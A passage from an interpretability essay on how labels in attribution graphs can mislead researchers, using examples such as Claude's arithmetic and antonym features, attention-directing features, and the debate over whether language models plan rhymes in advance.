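A labeler can also miss a step, especially when judging a node's output by its logit list. Claude's _6 + _9 feature helps it predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing this feature has only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but a strong enough effect through later features for the sum to change the answer. Replacing it with a _9 + _9 feature turns 1995 into 1998. A labeler who saw the weak direct effect might leave the node out as unimportant. The diagram would then lead from the journal and volume number to the year with no arithmetic in between, as if the model had memorized the citation. A total effect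 much larger than the direct effect is the sign of such a step.

### Opposite effects under one label

When labels are based on excerpts, features that promote a concept and features that suppress it can end up in the same supernode. *ADAG* also found this mixture in groups made by standard clustering methods.

Comparing features' decoder vectors doesn't always reveal that a label is incomplete. Claude has some features that become active just before it gives the opposite of an adjective and others that do so just before it gives a synonym. Researchers can swap the two groups to get the other kind of answer. Yet Lindsey and colleagues report that every synonym feature's encoder vector has a positive dot product with every antonym feature's, so the same kinds of input push both toward firing. The decoder vectors hardly point in opposite directions either, since the most negative dot product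 among them is only slightly below zero. A labeler could reasonably call all of these features "relation between adjectives", and nothing in the graph would then explain why the model answers "large" instead of "little".

The intervention shows the difference. On prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressing the antonym features and activating the synonym features made the model give a synonym in each language. (The synonym features had to be at least about four times as active as they normally are, so this is better evidence of what they can do than of how much they usually do.)

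One sign of a mixed group in a graph is that the group's edge is much weaker than the edges of its members. Another is that suppressing the whole group barely changes the answer, while suppressing its members one at a time moves the answer in opposite directions.

### A sense that the prompt doesn't use

In the Dallas graph, the label "capital (economics)", taken from a feature's excerpts, adds a topic that the model may never have represented. A reader could then infer that the model first represents the financial meaning of "capital" and then selects the political one.

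Logit lists can cause the same error. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) searched for features that prepare a word several tokens before the model writes it. Some features passed all the tests even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted most appeared later in the text, and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task. The researchers think these features respond to several unrelated things. A label such as "planning to write 2" would be based on only the one token that fits.

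A label is suspect if it depends on a small part of the card, or if the node has no edges to other features about the supposed topic.

### Nodes that act by directing attention

Some nodes get an incomplete label even when the labeler reads both sides of the card. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from, and a feature can influence this without directly promoting any word or activating any later feature at its own position. Ordinary attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they have no edge for this effect.

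A head gives each earlier position a score, and positions with higher scores get more attention. Kamath and colleagues break this score down into contributions from pairs of features. In simplified form, for a head at position q that may attend to an earlier position k:

score(q, k) = sum over all pairs of aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

A feature at the current token and a feature at an earlier token can together raise an attention head's score for the earlier token. The increase depends on both features' activations, the vectors they write, and a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Suppose two earlier tokens would each score 1, but one such pair adds 3 to the first token's score. The head's attention is proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the first token gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%, of the attention. Switching off either feature in the pair drops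 that to 50%. A feature can therefore determine which information reaches the answer even when its logit list shows nothing relevant.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, features that fire on names of aunts and uncles are active on "Sally". The label "name of an aunt or uncle" accurately describes what they detect, but it leaves out that they also cause heads at the second "Aunt" to attend back to "Sally". When the researchers removed this effect from a set of heads, without changing the features' other effects, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending to "Sally".

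On the French prompt for the opposite of "petit", features for the concept of an opposite help certain attention heads attend to the adjective, and those heads turn "small" into "large". Suppressing these features' effect on attention made Claude write "petit" or French words with a similar meaning. In a graph with frozen attention, these nodes would seem to detect a request for an opposite but have little effect. The label "opposite, directs attention to the adjective" would explain why they matter.

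The same analysis supplied part of what was missing from the graph for the multiple-choice question about World War II. The researchers found heads that tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice. When they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and activated them on option A or C, Claude's answer changed accordingly. It is still unclear how the model computes those features, because much of their input is hidden in error nodes.

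One sign of this error is an important edge between two positions when nothing explains why the model attended to the earlier one. Another is a pair of prompts in which similar nodes lead to opposite results. In the banana questions, the features on "banana" feed a "plausible properties" feature in one case and a "discordant statements" feature in the other. The two cases differ in which attention heads carry the information. A third possible sign is that an intervention has an effect when attention patterns can change but not when the researcher holds them fixed.

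The newer method has drawbacks. It uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the current prompt. It also explains a head's score for only one position at a time. How much a head attends to one position depends on its scores for the others, so a node may matter because it lowers another position's score, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand.

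### Is the "rabbit" node a plan?

Claims about planning depend on labels more than most claims do. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. A label based only on the contexts where these features are active would be "rabbit", which would wrongly imply that the poem had already mentioned one. A label based only on their outputs would be "say rabbit", which would wrongly imply that the word comes next. Neither label expresses the researchers' claim that the model has already chosen "rabbit" as the last word and writes the line to reach it.

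*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* turns this claim into two conditions. The node must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later, and it must cause the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. Finding information about a future word isn't enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 contains information about its later outputs without planning them. Similarly, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but it doesn't need that representation to write "is".

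The "rabbit" node seems to do more than recognize the rhyme. The graph has separate features for the sound at the end of "grab it", and these activate both "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude end the line with "habit" more often. If those features represented only the sound, suppressing them should have weakened "habit" too. Activating a "green" feature made Claude end lines with "green" even when the first line ended in "light", so the feature can determine the last word without help from the rhyme.

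The node also doesn't promote "rabbit" as the next word, because the line starts with "His". When the researchers activated the "rabbit" features in another poem, Claude wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", with the word at the end of the line. One of the lines they list as a success ends in "hare", which also suggests that the features represent the animal and don't simply promote a token.

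"Plan" is a better label than "remembers rabbit" because the features also affect the words that come before "rabbit". In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which promote "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line to suit "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Lines that Claude wrote from scratch after such changes to its features also had a different structure.

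The strongest evidence of planning comes from suppressing features that were already active. Activating a new word shows that Claude can write toward it, but not that Claude normally chooses a word in advance. In a sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the activated word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. Yet the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They may have missed some features, or Claude may not always plan.

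### The river features before "North Fork"

Patel and colleagues found a similar-looking case in Gemma-2-2B. After "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model predicts "Fork". Its graph contains features for rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and the researchers suggest that the river features reflect planning.

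The evidence for this is weaker than for "rabbit". The continuation mentions a river, but that doesn't show that the river features caused the mention. These features may only detect that a road is following a natural feature, or they may promote "Fork" because rivers often have that word in their names. Once "Fork" is in the text, the model could add "of the Flathead River" with no earlier plan for a river.

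Suppressing the river features at "North" would help show what they do. If the model still predicts "Fork", it probably doesn't need the features for that word. If the prediction changes, the next test would be to suppress the features and insert "Fork" by hand. If the model still mentions a river afterward, the features mattered mainly for choosing "Fork". If it becomes less likely to mention one, that would be evidence that the features also carry information to later words. Until someone runs these tests, "river context, may promote 'Fork'" is a safer label than "planning to mention a river".

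*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a test of this kind for a similar short-range case. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" while "accountant" features are active. The researchers tested whether these features might raise "an" directly, because the vectors for "accountant" and "an" are similar. When they boosted such features but froze all the others, the effect was much weaker, and it hurt the choice of article as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through later features that promote "a" or "an". The label "plans 'accountant', leads to 'an'" is well supported, whereas "say 'an'" would leave out the reason for the choice.

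### Criteria for planning, and what they find

Nainani and colleagues tried to make the decision more mechanical. A feature counts as planning a later word only if it meets two criteria:

- Future-Token Encoding: the later word is among the tokens the feature promotes most.
- Precursor Influence: subtracting the feature's output at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the planned word, and removes the planned word from the text.

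A case counts as improvisation if a feature promotes the word but affects the text only just before the word appears. It counts as "can't say" if the word is already in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for the carrot poem. No group of features met both criteria, and features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word. The researchers conclude that this model improvised, whereas Claude had planned. So a "habit" node in Gemma's graph and a "rabbit" node in Claude's could have equally simple labels but play different roles.

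They also ran their tests on 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the other 36 got neither verdict. The base model, from before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it was preparing two competing continuations, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the correct formula. (The instruction-tuned model's perfect score isn't informative, since the researchers chose only tasks it had solved.)

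A weakness of these criteria is that they don't test what makes the feature fire. The first uses only the output side, and it relies on logit lists even in layer 0, where they are least reliable. In one example, a layer 0 feature on the word "find" supposedly plans a "2" that the model needs much later, in the formula for tetrahedral numbers. If the prompt named the numbers only after "find", the feature couldn't have carried information about which formula was needed. The intervention shows that the feature matters, but the label "planning to write 2" seems doubtful. A case from layer 17 is more convincing. A feature active just before the model writes "digits" promotes "sort", and suppressing that feature makes the model start a different program that never sorts.

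Maar, Paperno and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no features in *What's the plan?* (2026). They collect one set of first lines that end in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and another set that end in a different rhyme, such as "-ight". They average the model's internal activity over each set, at the last word or the line break, and subtract one average from the other. They then add 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity as it reads a new first line. If the second line ends in the new rhyme, they count this as evidence of forward planning. After a first line ending in "wing", for example, one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

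To test whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the last word again. All 23 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under the changed rhyme led back to the new rhyme about as reliably. In a second experiment with questions, pushing a model toward a noun that starts with a consonant also made it use "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at about 1 billion parameters.

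This seems to contradict the result for Gemma-2-2B, but Nainani and colleagues look for one chosen word, while Maar and colleagues mostly look for a rhyme, which many words could satisfy. The change Maar and colleagues make to the last word of the first line also alters how the model represents that word. If the model now represents "wing" as a word ending in "-ight", it may attend back to that word when producing the rhyme, without having chosen an ending in advance. The results for the words in between are better evidence of planning, because they show that the expected rhyme affects the rest of the line.

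Changing the line break instead of the last word had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar divide among 14 models. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme word from the activity at the line break. But when the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 67% of completions, while every other model did so in at most 7%. The others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

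*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also draws cautious conclusions about couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in larger Qwen-3 models, but the rest of the second line didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original line did. These models have features labeled "near end of a line of poetry" that cause them to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. A reader could easily dismiss such a node as a punctuation feature. In a few couplets, a "say night" feature is active slightly before a phrase like "in the night", so even a correct "say X" label can leave open whether X comes next or a few words later.

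For a node on the line break, the label should therefore depend on how far the evidence goes:

| Evidence | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| The rhyme can be predicted from the node's activity | "-ight rhyme present" |
| Changing the node changes the rhyme | "sets an -ight rhyme" |
| Suppressing the node removes one word and changes the words leading up to it | "planning to end on 'night'" |

### What imperfect labels are good enough for

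Someone could object that this asks too much of a label. Ameisen and colleagues found that rough labels were enough to reveal significant structure in their graphs. Lindsey and colleagues describe the short labels in their interactive graphs as very rough interpretations, and Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. A bad label also doesn't affect the edges, which come from the model's weights and activity, and anyone with the full graph can open a card and correct the label.

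The objection is right for claims about which concepts are involved. Either "Texas" or "say Texas" is enough to show that the model represents something about the state, and to help a researcher decide which nodes to test. Patel and colleagues' 97 successes out of 100 are good evidence for such claims, even though their matching rule would accept "say Islam" for "Islam". Rough labels are also enough to show that the Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same shape, because the two graphs would match just as well if the labeler had put "say" in front of both "Texas" and "California".

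For the same reason, the match can't show what the two state groups do. We need to know both what activates the relevant nodes and what they affect before we can claim that the model reasons in two steps, that it considered and rejected an answer, that it planned a word, or that one concept supports or suppresses another. Even if the graph's edges are correct, they can't settle these questions when the labels omit the relevant side.

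Claims that something is absent need the most care. A reader might conclude that a graph has no step for choosing a capital when the step is there under the label "prepositions before places". Automated searches make this mistake more likely to go unnoticed. When Patel and colleagues used a language model to pick 10 of 1,000 graphs for review, the model relied mainly on the names of the groups. Reviewers could correct a misleading name in one of those ten graphs, but they would not review a graph that the model passed over because a bad label made it look uninteresting.
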